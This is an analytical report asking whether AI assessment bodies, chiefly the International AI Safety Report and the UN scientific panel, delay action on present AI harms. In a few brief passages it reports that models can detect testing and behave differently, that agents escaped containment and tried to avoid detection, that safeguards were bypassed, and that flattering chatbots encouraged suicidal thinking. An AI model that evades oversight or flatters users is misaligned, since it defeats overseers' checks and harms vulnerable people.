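# Studying AI Risks or Acting on Present Harms: Is Scientific Assessment Too Slow?

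## What the two sides disagree about

Since 2023, governments have set up scientific bodies to study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Britain opened the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. The United Nations created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Experts at these bodies test AI models, review research and report to governments, but very few of the bodies can order a company to do anything.

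Critics of scientific assessment bodies complain that a body that can only study will treat harm as something to study. A patient whom a faulty program has cut off from care needs that care restored and someone to answer for the mistake, not more research. The human-rights group Manushya Foundation (2026) made this criticism of the UN panel's first report, arguing that there had never been a shortage of evidence, only of "political will". In its view, a panel mandated to assess risk "without actual authority" was always going to disappoint.

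Defenders answer that science informs action and does not replace it. UN News (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, argued that policymakers must understand AI systems to act effectively. When reporters asked Bengio why the panel makes no policy recommendations, the answer was that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." The defence depends on somebody with power acting while the scientists work, and whether anybody does is a question of fact that general argument will not settle.

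### Harms, risks and responses

People on both sides use the terms *present harm* and *risk* loosely. A present harm is damage that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or groups. For example, an applicant might lose a flat because the landlord's AI screening program confuses her with a stranger of the same name who has unpaid debts. A risk is a harm that may occur, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. If the landlord plans to let next year's version of the program send out eviction notices unchecked, the chance that a paying tenant will get one is a risk.

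A *scientific assessment* is a structured review in which experts summarize existing knowledge on a subject for policymakers, usually under a rule against recommending policy. Here, housing researchers might collect every study of screening errors and tell the minister how common the errors are, without recommending a response. A *first-response measure* is a quick and often provisional step that limits harm before anyone fully understands its causes. For example, the landlord might switch the program off for a month. *Accountability* means arrangements that make those who caused a harm explain it, stop it, and compensate the victim or pay a penalty. In this case, the applicant would learn why she was rejected, the vendor would correct her record, and a court would make the vendor pay for the weeks she spent in a hotel.

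Even specialists often confuse harm with risk. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else fails. They suspect that the confusion suits companies, since a firm that talks about risks can avoid talking about damage it has already done. They offer little evidence about companies' motives, and the distinction is less clear than they suggest, because a program that has harmed one applicant is a risk to the next. The distinction still matters for remedies, because full accountability includes compensation, and nobody can be compensated until a harm has happened.

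### Who can do what

Britain's AI Safety Institute evaluates AI systems but does not regulate them, which is the usual arrangement. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding document, describes it as "not a regulator" and says it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Its evaluations would help governments and companies decide and serve as an early warning. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found the same design in the United States and Japan, where the institutes do research, help write standards and cooperate with one another, but have no regulatory powers.

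Even the testing depends on companies' goodwill, because the British institute that does it has no legal power to compel them to share models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access came back after 17 days. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, a power to halt a deployment, and adequate routes to redress. The committee also insisted that decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, which answers to Parliament, with scientists informing them. Some of this may change soon. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion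 to inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

The American institute is a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department later turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its third and current name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its staff work through voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards. They must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

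The United States government has also acted with little regard to its own testers. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and scientific study did not delay the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the president's advisers and business leaders fought over the controls, while evaluations by CAISI, the government's testing institute, seem to have had little influence. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

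Europe has given both jobs to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The office can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers date only from 2 August 2026. The obligations they enforce had applied since the year before, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, so the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. None of these powers compensates injured people, who generally need a court or a legislature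 willing to set up a compensation scheme.

Governments choose whether to separate study from the power to act, and the European arrangement shows that they can combine the two. An assessment body without that power cannot itself delay an order. If study causes delay, it is because the people who hold the power wait for a report or cite one as their reason for not acting.

### Two questions that people run together

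The debate involves two separate questions, whether to study or to act and whether to focus on present harms or future risks, and people hold all four combinations of views. The questions are easy to confuse because the best-known assessment bodies mostly study future risks, so they draw criticism both from people who object to more study and from people who object to the focus on future risks.

Some want more study of present harms. In its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024), Data & Society, an American research institute, asked NIST for this. The institute's researchers wanted a sociotechnical approach, which examines how people and institutions use a system as well as the system itself, with interviews and observation alongside numbers. In Britain, The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*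 reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, was "deeply concerned" when the government's own institute stopped focusing on bias.

Others want immediate action on risks that have not yet materialised. The Commons committee, for example, calls for safety evidence before release and a power to stop deployment. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, fear that AI could escape human control. They want governments to monitor large uses of computing power and independent auditors to inspect AI laboratories.

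| | Present harms | Future risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Study** | Data & Society: NIST should examine how AI systems harm people in real settings | UK government: a state institute should test advanced models so that their abilities do not take the country by surprise |
| **Act** | Manushya Foundation: the evidence is in, and the UN should treat the large technology companies as a power to constrain | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee: ministers should close the gaps in the law, including the lack of a power to halt deployment |

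Few of these people would accept being placed in only one cell. In 2023 the UK government included bias, discrimination and psychological effects among the things its institute would evaluate. Brauner and Chan reject the choice between present harms and future risks because, they argue, the two share root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. They cite a health system that meant to allocate care by need but used past spending to measure it. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Another is competition, which pushes firms to release systems without enough checks and with little accountability afterwards. Auditing and human oversight would help with both present harms and future risks.

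This is persuasive as an argument about causes, but it is less useful to an agency with a fixed staff. The authors concede that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, and an evaluator who spends a month on biological weapons has not spent it on welfare software. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement, the government created a team to research criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which is a present harm. The institute therefore kept the present harms that count as crime or security issues and dropped bias.

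### From the 2023 quarrel to the letter to NIST

The disagreement goes back to 2023 and to two groups of researchers. One, usually associated with "AI safety", worried about advanced systems that people might fail to control. The other, associated with "AI ethics", worked on discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and AI executives, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That August, Brauner and Chan, who had helped collect the signatures, wrote that the objection they had heard most often was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already under way.

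Politicians tried to unite the two groups. On 1 November 2023, as Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, argued in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that the shared label would limit remedies to auditing, evaluation and reporting requirements, and would leave alone the business practices that make harmful systems profitable. He cited the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans facing mob violence, which by one historical account ended up modernising police bureaucracy. The analogy explains his worry well, but it is not evidence about AI policy. His objection also differs from the complaint that assessment is too slow, because an agency could move quickly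 and still offer only audits.

Four months later, Chen was one of two contacts for a letter asking the government for more measurement, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), dated 18 March. The 21 organisations that signed it included the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports, Mozilla and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Some of the signatories belonged to the consortium that advised the US AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society, the letter responded to a focus on "more speculative 'existential' risks" among some people in industry and government.

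The signatories accepted that new kinds of risk deserved some attention, but they objected to this taking attention away from existing harms. They said a large body of evidence already existed for those harms, while the evidence on existential risk remained in many ways speculative. Their footnotes cite research on language models that repeat race-based medicine, an investigation of algorithms that cut off care for elderly patients, and the arrest of a pregnant woman after a false facial recognition match. Such evidence proves that a harm occurs, but some of it, like the arrest, is a single case and cannot show how often the harm occurs.

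The signatories' requests were fairly modest. They asked NIST to staff and fund all the tasks that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given it, not only those on novel risks. They wanted the Safety Institute to cover "more prosaic automated decision systems" as well as highly advanced AI. They also asked NIST to develop evidence-based methods to identify, measure and mitigate harm, which they expected to work for future risks too. They left bans and penalties to enforcement agencies and civil rights offices, whose work NIST would complement.

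The letter therefore suggests that people can criticize AI safety institutes without opposing study. Its signatories held that evidence of harm was plentiful, but that the methods for dealing with it had "a long way to go" before anyone had consolidated and tested them. Both can be true, because knowing that a program wrongly denies people benefits is enough to suspend it but may not be enough to write a good auditing standard.

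The signatories did not get what they asked for. The American institute's current remit directs its evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not include discrimination. The administration had changed in the meantime, and its stated priorities were national security, American dominance in standards and lighter regulation, none of which is the concern expressed in the 2023 extinction statement. Money was also short, and those who made the request had mentioned budget cuts at NIST and the hard choices that would follow. The omission of discrimination is therefore not proof that fear of future AI pushed present harms aside.

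### Three claims to test

The quarrel leaves three claims that critics often make together, though any one of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that the evidence already exists. Whether this is true depends on what people knew, when they knew it, and whether those who knew could act. Proof that a system has hurt somebody may be available years before an agreed estimate of how many people it has hurt, and some remedies need more proof than others. The claim also looks stronger for harms that have happened than for risks, where the United Nations panel warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

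Another claim is that study delays action. This is true only if someone with the power to act waited for an assessment, or used one as an excuse, and would probably have acted sooner without it. A slow response is not evidence for the claim if it merely happened while experts were writing a report, or if it stalled for lack of legal powers or political will.

Critics also claim that attention to future risks takes attention away from present harms. This could happen in public opinion, which researchers have studied with experiments, or in agencies' budgets and remits, where the evidence comes mostly from documents. An agency may drop one of the two problems even if voters care about both.

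## The International AI Safety Report and the problem of late evidence

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. It helps test the claim that the evidence already exists, because it cites sources for its findings and lists the gaps in what researchers know. The report itself says that much of the evidence on AI arrives too late, and calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma".

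### How the report is made

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, mandated the report series, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The British government commissions it, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), by the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Yoshua Bengio chairs the series and also co-chairs the UN panel.

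Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second full edition how the report is written. More than 30 people, many from universities and research organisations, write the text. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then goes to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers adopt comments where they see fit, so no government or company has a veto.

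The advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although American developers produced almost two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024. American companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, do take part as reviewers. They can correct technical mistakes, but they can also dispute findings about their own products before publication.

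For the second edition, the writers considered scientific, technical and socioeconomic work published before December 2025. They cite journal articles as well as company reports, blog posts and preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. A stricter rule might have improved the average quality of the sources, but would have made the evidence older.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio's reason for the same rule at the UN panel was that recommendations would politicise the work. That probably applies here too, since nominees of China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia would struggle to agree on any recommendations. The rule also makes the report easy for governments to welcome. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition without committing their governments to anything new.

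The first full report appeared in January 2025, after an interim version. Two shorter "key updates" followed that year, on 15 October (PR Newswire, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025) and 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

| Date | Publication | AI summit at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul, May 2024 |
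| January 2025 | First full report | Paris, February 2025 |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and risks | None |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | None |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | India, February 2026 |

The larger reports have all come out close to a summit, so the calendar seems to follow diplomacy more than the pace of research.

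### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of how those systems affect people. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Policymakers therefore have to decide whether to act before they know how serious a risk is or which safeguards work. Acting early may entrench a rule that does nothing or does harm, but people may get hurt while policymakers wait for conclusive data. The UN panel described the same dilemma in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

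Rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, show how an early rule can go wrong. Some governments impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set threshold. This made sense while developers improved models mainly by using more compute in training. They have since found that a model also gives better answers when it computes for longer each time it is used. A model can now become more capable without crossing the threshold, so the rule may not cover it.

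Evidence arrives slowly partly for scientific reasons. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In one experiment that the International AI Safety Report cites, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

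The other main cause is secrecy, and governments can do more about that. Companies know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of it is a legitimate trade secret, but a legislature could get withheld evidence sooner by requiring disclosure.

The dilemma is also much weaker for harms that have already happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media, but consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future systems. They focused on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because the dilemma is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". As a result, the 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. They expect other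 bodies, such as the UN panel, to cover these. This division of work is reasonable, but a minister who reads only this report will learn little about discriminatory welfare programs.

### Ways to act before the evidence is complete

The International AI Safety Report describes several ways of coping with the dilemma, without recommending any. One is to adopt rules whose main purpose is to produce information, known in this debate as evidence-seeking policy. Such rules might require companies to report incidents and disclose safety tests, or legally protect employees who reveal problems. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures. These rules largely avoid the dilemma, because a government gets the evidence by acting early. They still take companies time and money, and reporting an incident does not by itself help the person it harmed.

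Another approach is to decide in advance how to respond if evidence of danger appears. In an "if-then commitment", a developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and says what safeguards it will add if a model has it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents of this kind. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and the International AI Safety Report notes that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

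Companies have also acted without proof of danger. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone build chemical or biological weapons. This suggests that people can take precautions well before the science is settled if the burden is small enough and the possible harm is bad enough.

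It is less clear how well the safeguards work. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. The update therefore discusses using several imperfect safeguards together, so that one may catch what another misses. It also discusses preparing society to cope with the failures that get through, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure.

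### How late the evidence is

Producing the report adds little delay. The second edition came out about two months after its cut-off for evidence, but some of its findings were a good deal older.

The oldest figure examined here concerns the present harm of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. The 2026 edition states, "Studies show that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic." The figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, which Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at the company Deeptrace published in 2019, more than six years before the 2026 edition appeared. In the meantime the technology had changed almost completely. The 2026 edition itself says that many tools are now cheap or free and need no technical skill, and that schools report students using "nudify" apps to make sexual images of their classmates. A 2019 count of videos does not cover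 those images.

The capability findings were much more recent, but they went out of date faster. According to the International AI Safety Report, the best AI systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a human expert just over two hours. That figure dates from August 2025, about six months before publication. The report also gave a doubling time of roughly seven months for the length of task AI could complete. At that pace, two hours would have become nearly four by publication and about ten by December 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but by late 2026 leading systems did often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

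The *International AI Safety Report*'s statements about what AI cannot do went out of date fastest. In February 2026 it stated that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics problems that require novel insight. By July AI had helped to settle a longstanding open problem in mathematics, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* for the Center for AI Safety.

The International AI Safety Report had also stated in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of "loss of control", defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. On 23 September 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had recently escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection. An agent can break out of containment without escaping control for good,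 so the February statement may still be correct as worded. But anyone who took it as reassurance for the whole year would have been badly surprised.

The Deeptrace figure was out of date, but governments could have acted in 2019 on its main finding, that people mostly used deepfake videos for pornography. An old capability figure, by contrast, can mislead a government into thinking it has more time than it does. Outdated evidence is therefore a stronger excuse for slow action on new capabilities than for slow action on sexual deepfakes.

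### Whether the updates helped

Bengio and colleagues added the key updates because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. In January 2025, "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, the group was calling them "background infrastructure". In those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 percent. On another test, the best models' success rate in reproducing real software vulnerabilities rose from below 10 percent to almost 30. Developers achieved most of the gains in reasoning without larger training runs, which weakened the case for rules based on training compute.

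The updates did shorten the lag for fast-moving measurements. The First Key Update had published the two-hour figure for software tasks by mid-October 2025, about two months after the measurement and nearly four months before the full report included the same figure in February.

The updates did much less for present harms. They covered capabilities, the risks that follow from them, and safeguards. Publishing more often would not have fixed the deepfake figure anyway, unless somebody had done a new count. The authors describe reviews like theirs as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field", and more frequent reviews help only if researchers have new findings to include.

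### Documented cases and unknown numbers

The critics' claim that the evidence already exists is partly true. On AI-generated content and crime, the International AI Safety Report says that the occurrence of scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". It also says that the overall prevalence of AI-generated sexual images of children is unclear, and that there is little systematic evidence from outside the laboratory on the use of AI to manipulate people.

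Most of the evidence on harm from AI-generated content comes from collections of individual cases. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents, and the monthly number involving such content has risen significantly since 2021. But the monitor can include only cases that somebody reports. A company that has paid a fraudster with a cloned voice may keep quiet out of embarrassment, and a girl whose classmates have made fake nudes of her may tell nobody. The count can also rise because journalists have become more interested. It is good evidence that the harm happens, but it does not show what share of people suffer it.

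Several of the report's figures on sexual deepfakes look like measures of prevalence, but most of them are not:

- The 96 percent from 2019 describes what deepfake videos contain. If advertisers flooded the internet with harmless deepfakes, the percentage would fall even while the number of victims rose.
- In a British survey, 15 percent of adults said they had seen deepfake pornographic images. This measures how many people come across the images, and one widely shared picture could account for many of them.
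- In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent, or roughly 350 people, said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. This comes closest to a rate of victimisation. It is probably too low in one respect, since some victims never find out.

How much prevalence matters depends on the remedy. A platform can take down an image, and a court can award damages, on the evidence of a single case. A government may be able to ban an app designed to undress people in photographs without knowing how many people use it. Prevalence matters more when officials divide a budget, for example between investigating fake sexual images and investigating voice-clone fraud. It also matters when they check whether a law has worked, because they can't measure a decline without a starting figure.

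The stronger argument for assessment is that knowing a harm is real does not tell a government what will reduce it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels on AI-generated videos raised the share of viewers who correctly identified such videos only from 10.7 to 21.6 percent. Tools that detect deepfakes did about 50 percent worse on real-world examples than on the usual test sets. Even perfect detection would not help a child depicted in a fake sexual image, because the image does harm when everyone knows it is fake. A government that had rushed to mandate labels would have had good evidence of the harm but poor evidence that labels would reduce it. Removing sexual content from training data looks more promising, which Bengio and colleagues could say only because researchers had studied it.

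### Official use of the report

Governments have circulated the report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republishes it and names the Australians who contributed. Republishing the report makes it official reading, but doesn't amount to a decision based on it. The report's repeated warnings about the risks of waiting also give little support to any official who would use the gaps in the evidence as an excuse for delay. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the chair said at the launch in February 2026 that the slow progress on managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

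Officials who need an answer about a particular model cannot get it from a yearly review. Hiscott and colleagues reported that before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, the US government asked the company to limit the preview to trusted partners so that there was time to assess what the model could do. Officials were able to restrict access first and study the model during the restriction because it was not yet on general sale.

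## The UN scientific panel's first report and its critics

Bengio and colleagues left bias and several other present harms out of the 2026 International AI Safety Report and expected bodies such as the UN Scientific Panel to cover them. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and criticism followed within days. The critics disagree on many points, including whether the panel should exist.

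### Timetable and mandate

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Less than four months later they released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

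The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which all UN member states can discuss AI policy. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the new report as its scientific starting point. The panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The arrangement is partly meant to give poorer countries the same information as rich ones. Euronews (2026) quoted UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the panel would let every country take part "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity.

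The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its members may report, for example, that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that outsiders see only the results the companies share. But they may not tell governments to require independent tests. The resolution also limits the panel's work to non-military uses of AI.

The members did not follow this strictly. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". They also wrote that "the most urgent governance shift required" is from policing individual posts to regulating the design of persuasive systems. These are effectively recommendations, although the panel did not specify which government should do what, or by when.

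### What the panel found on present harms

The panel reported several kinds of harm that have already happened. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse have spread rapidly, and by one estimate 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter their users have encouraged paranoid and suicidal thinking in vulnerable people. Machine translation in Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has replaced "smallpox" with "syphilis" and "antibiotics" with "insecticides". In one election, automated calls used clones of a head of state's voice to urge people not to vote.

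The panel stated some of these findings more firmly in one place than in another. Its summary of the chapter on child safety refers to "documented cases of serious harm including death", but the detailed finding below it is that court cases *allege* that chatbots' failures led to deaths. Similarly, the panel wrote that deepfakes had heavily influenced elections in documented cases, but 15 pages later acknowledged that experts dispute this. A minister who read only the firmer versions would think both questions settled. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to make disagreements visible and to use wording that tells readers how strong the evidence is (calibrated language), changes that would have improved both passages.

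Discrimination gets much less space. The panel wrote, citing research, that biased AI can lead to illegal discrimination, often against women, children and racial minorities, but it described no wrongful arrests or wrongly denied benefits. Its report is mainly about general-purpose AI, while the programs that score benefit claims usually do only that. Tucker and colleagues complained that the harms of existing systems received much thinner treatment than catastrophic risk. They are right about automated decisions, but less so about sexual deepfakes and chatbots, which the panel discussed at some length. The two best-known international assessments therefore offer little to a minister worried about welfare software.

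The panel also listed areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to growth in the whole economy
- what AI does to employment, where one study found a relative fall of about 15 percent among young Americans in exposed occupations and Danish studies found almost no effect
- how far AI helps groups other than states to misuse chemical and biological technology
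- how much energy and water AI uses, since nobody has set a standard way to report it
- the full effects of the supply chain, from mining to data labelling to discarded hardware
- whether existing laws, standards and voluntary commitments work
- the long-term effects on individuals and on society

Most of these gaps concern the size of an effect or what would reduce it. The panel did not list any doubts about whether people make sexual deepfakes or whether biased systems discriminate.

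The panel proposed two next steps. One is a series of short briefs on pressing issues, possibly including child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The panel issued a brief in September 2026. The other step is to take account of what governments say at the Global Dialogue. Both amount to more study and consultation, which is about all that the panel's mandate allows.

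### Manushya Foundation on political will

The Manushya Foundation had opposed the panel's creation, arguing during earlier UN negotiations that it would duplicate the work of two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. In its statement on the preliminary report, the foundation accepted that "the science is real" but concluded that the problem was a lack of political will. It complained that the panel had documented great concentrations of wealth and profit-driven harm to vulnerable users, then fallen back on training programmes, literacy campaigns and impact assessments. It wanted the panel to name the ownership and business model of the big technology companies as its central finding.

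The panel agreed with part of this, and its work gives little excuse to a government that has done nothing about sexual deepfakes. "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them," the panel wrote. At the report's launch press conference, Ressa said that coordination and independent measurement were lacking, not tools, according to the United Nations transcript.

But a government that accepts the evidence and wants to act may still lack the engineers to check what a company tells it. According to the United Nations report, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The report also cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that are not engaged in the major discussions on AI governance.

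A government may also be unsure which action would work. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use but little evidence of their real-world effects.

Manushya Foundation's complaint that the panel was frightened of the word ownership is half right. The panel listed "who owns the stack" (the chips, computing power and models on which AI services depend) among the questions that may need deeper study, and it named ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as companies that dominate steps in the supply chain. But it didn't pursue the question, and suggested only that a proposed Global Fund on AI might help countries that lack computing power. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* explains why money alone may not change much. A country can build its own data centres through its own firms and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American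 cloud services and OpenAI's models.

Manushya Foundation also argues that companies will go on exploiting lonely users until somebody removes the profit motive. The panel's account partly supports this causal claim, since companies gain when people keep talking to a chatbot. But the panel also reported that people prefer answers that agree with them, so a charity that trained a chatbot on its users' ratings might also produce one that flatters them. At the launch, Bengio partly supported the foundation's view, saying it was possible to build AI with a heavy focus on honest and factual answers, although this "may not be the most profitable way to develop AI".

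### Derechos Digitales on speed and local harm

Jamila Venturini and Marina Meira of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, want the panel to continue, unlike Manushya Foundation. In *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (2026), they call the panel's function "indispensable" and argue that decisions about whether an AI system respects human rights should not depend solely on what companies say or on shifting political priorities. But they object that careful scientific work is slower than the harm to communities, and that a global review will miss harms that depend on local conditions. A data centre, for example, affects the environment anywhere but does far more damage where water is already scarce.

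The panel worked quickly, but the research it reviews takes longer. Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, with figures that run through May. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI and jobs take one or two years, during which the technology advances. A quicker panel would still have to wait for those studies, because its job is to synthesise existing research.

The panel largely concedes the point about local harm, finding that the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. The Tigrinya mistranslations are a partial counterexample. This local danger reached a global report because researchers had examined machine translation for healthcare in neglected languages and published the results in 2025. Without that research, the panel would have had nothing to cite, but patients would have faced the same danger.

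Venturini and Meira want a ban or moratorium on AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and they do not ask governments to wait for better records first. They object that the panel cannot see everything, but they do not claim that its work has delayed action.

### A permanent mechanism for documenting harm

Venturini and Meira propose a permanent international mechanism for documenting harms from AI. It would work alongside the panel and let evidence from affected communities reach governments before academics agree on what that evidence means. They think connecting and strengthening existing institutions might be enough, without creating a new one.

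The reports would come from civil society organisations, investigative journalists, grassroots movements, trade unions and independent researchers. Many of them already collect such evidence with little money and no way to reach international decision-makers, so the proposal includes stable, independent funding for them.

Venturini and Meira's proposal is least developed on how reports would be checked. They call for shared documentation standards and formal channels for assessing the evidence systematically, but they do not specify who would assess it, how much proof a report would need, or whether the company could reply. These details matter because a few false reports could discredit many true ones.

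The evidence would then go to the UN's existing human rights bodies. Under the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine each other's human rights records, one country at a time. Treaty bodies are expert committees that monitor whether states keep to human rights treaties. Special procedures are independent experts, each covering a subject or a country, who can take up a complaint directly with a government. Venturini and Meira also want close coordination with bodies that deal with labour, the environment and discrimination against women.

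Suppose wells in a dry district begin to fail after a data centre opens. A residents' group would record the water levels, dates and affected households in a standard form. An assessor would compare these records with rainfall and nearby farms' water use, since the data centre might not be the cause. The file could then go to the UN's independent expert on the right to water, who could write to the government. This might happen fairly quickly, but the Universal Periodic Review would be much slower because each country's turn comes every four to five years. None of these bodies could order the company to use less water.

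Several systems for recording AI incidents already exist. The United Nations report mentions the OECD's monitor, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a European Union rule that will make providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents. These systems differ from the proposal mainly in who supplies the cases and who has to respond.

| System | Who supplies the cases | Who checks them | Who has to respond |
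|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and MIT databases | Mostly journalists, through published stories | Staff and software sort the cases but do not investigate them | Nobody |
| EU incident reporting | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems | The company investigates, and national authorities review its report | The company, and the authority if it finds a danger |
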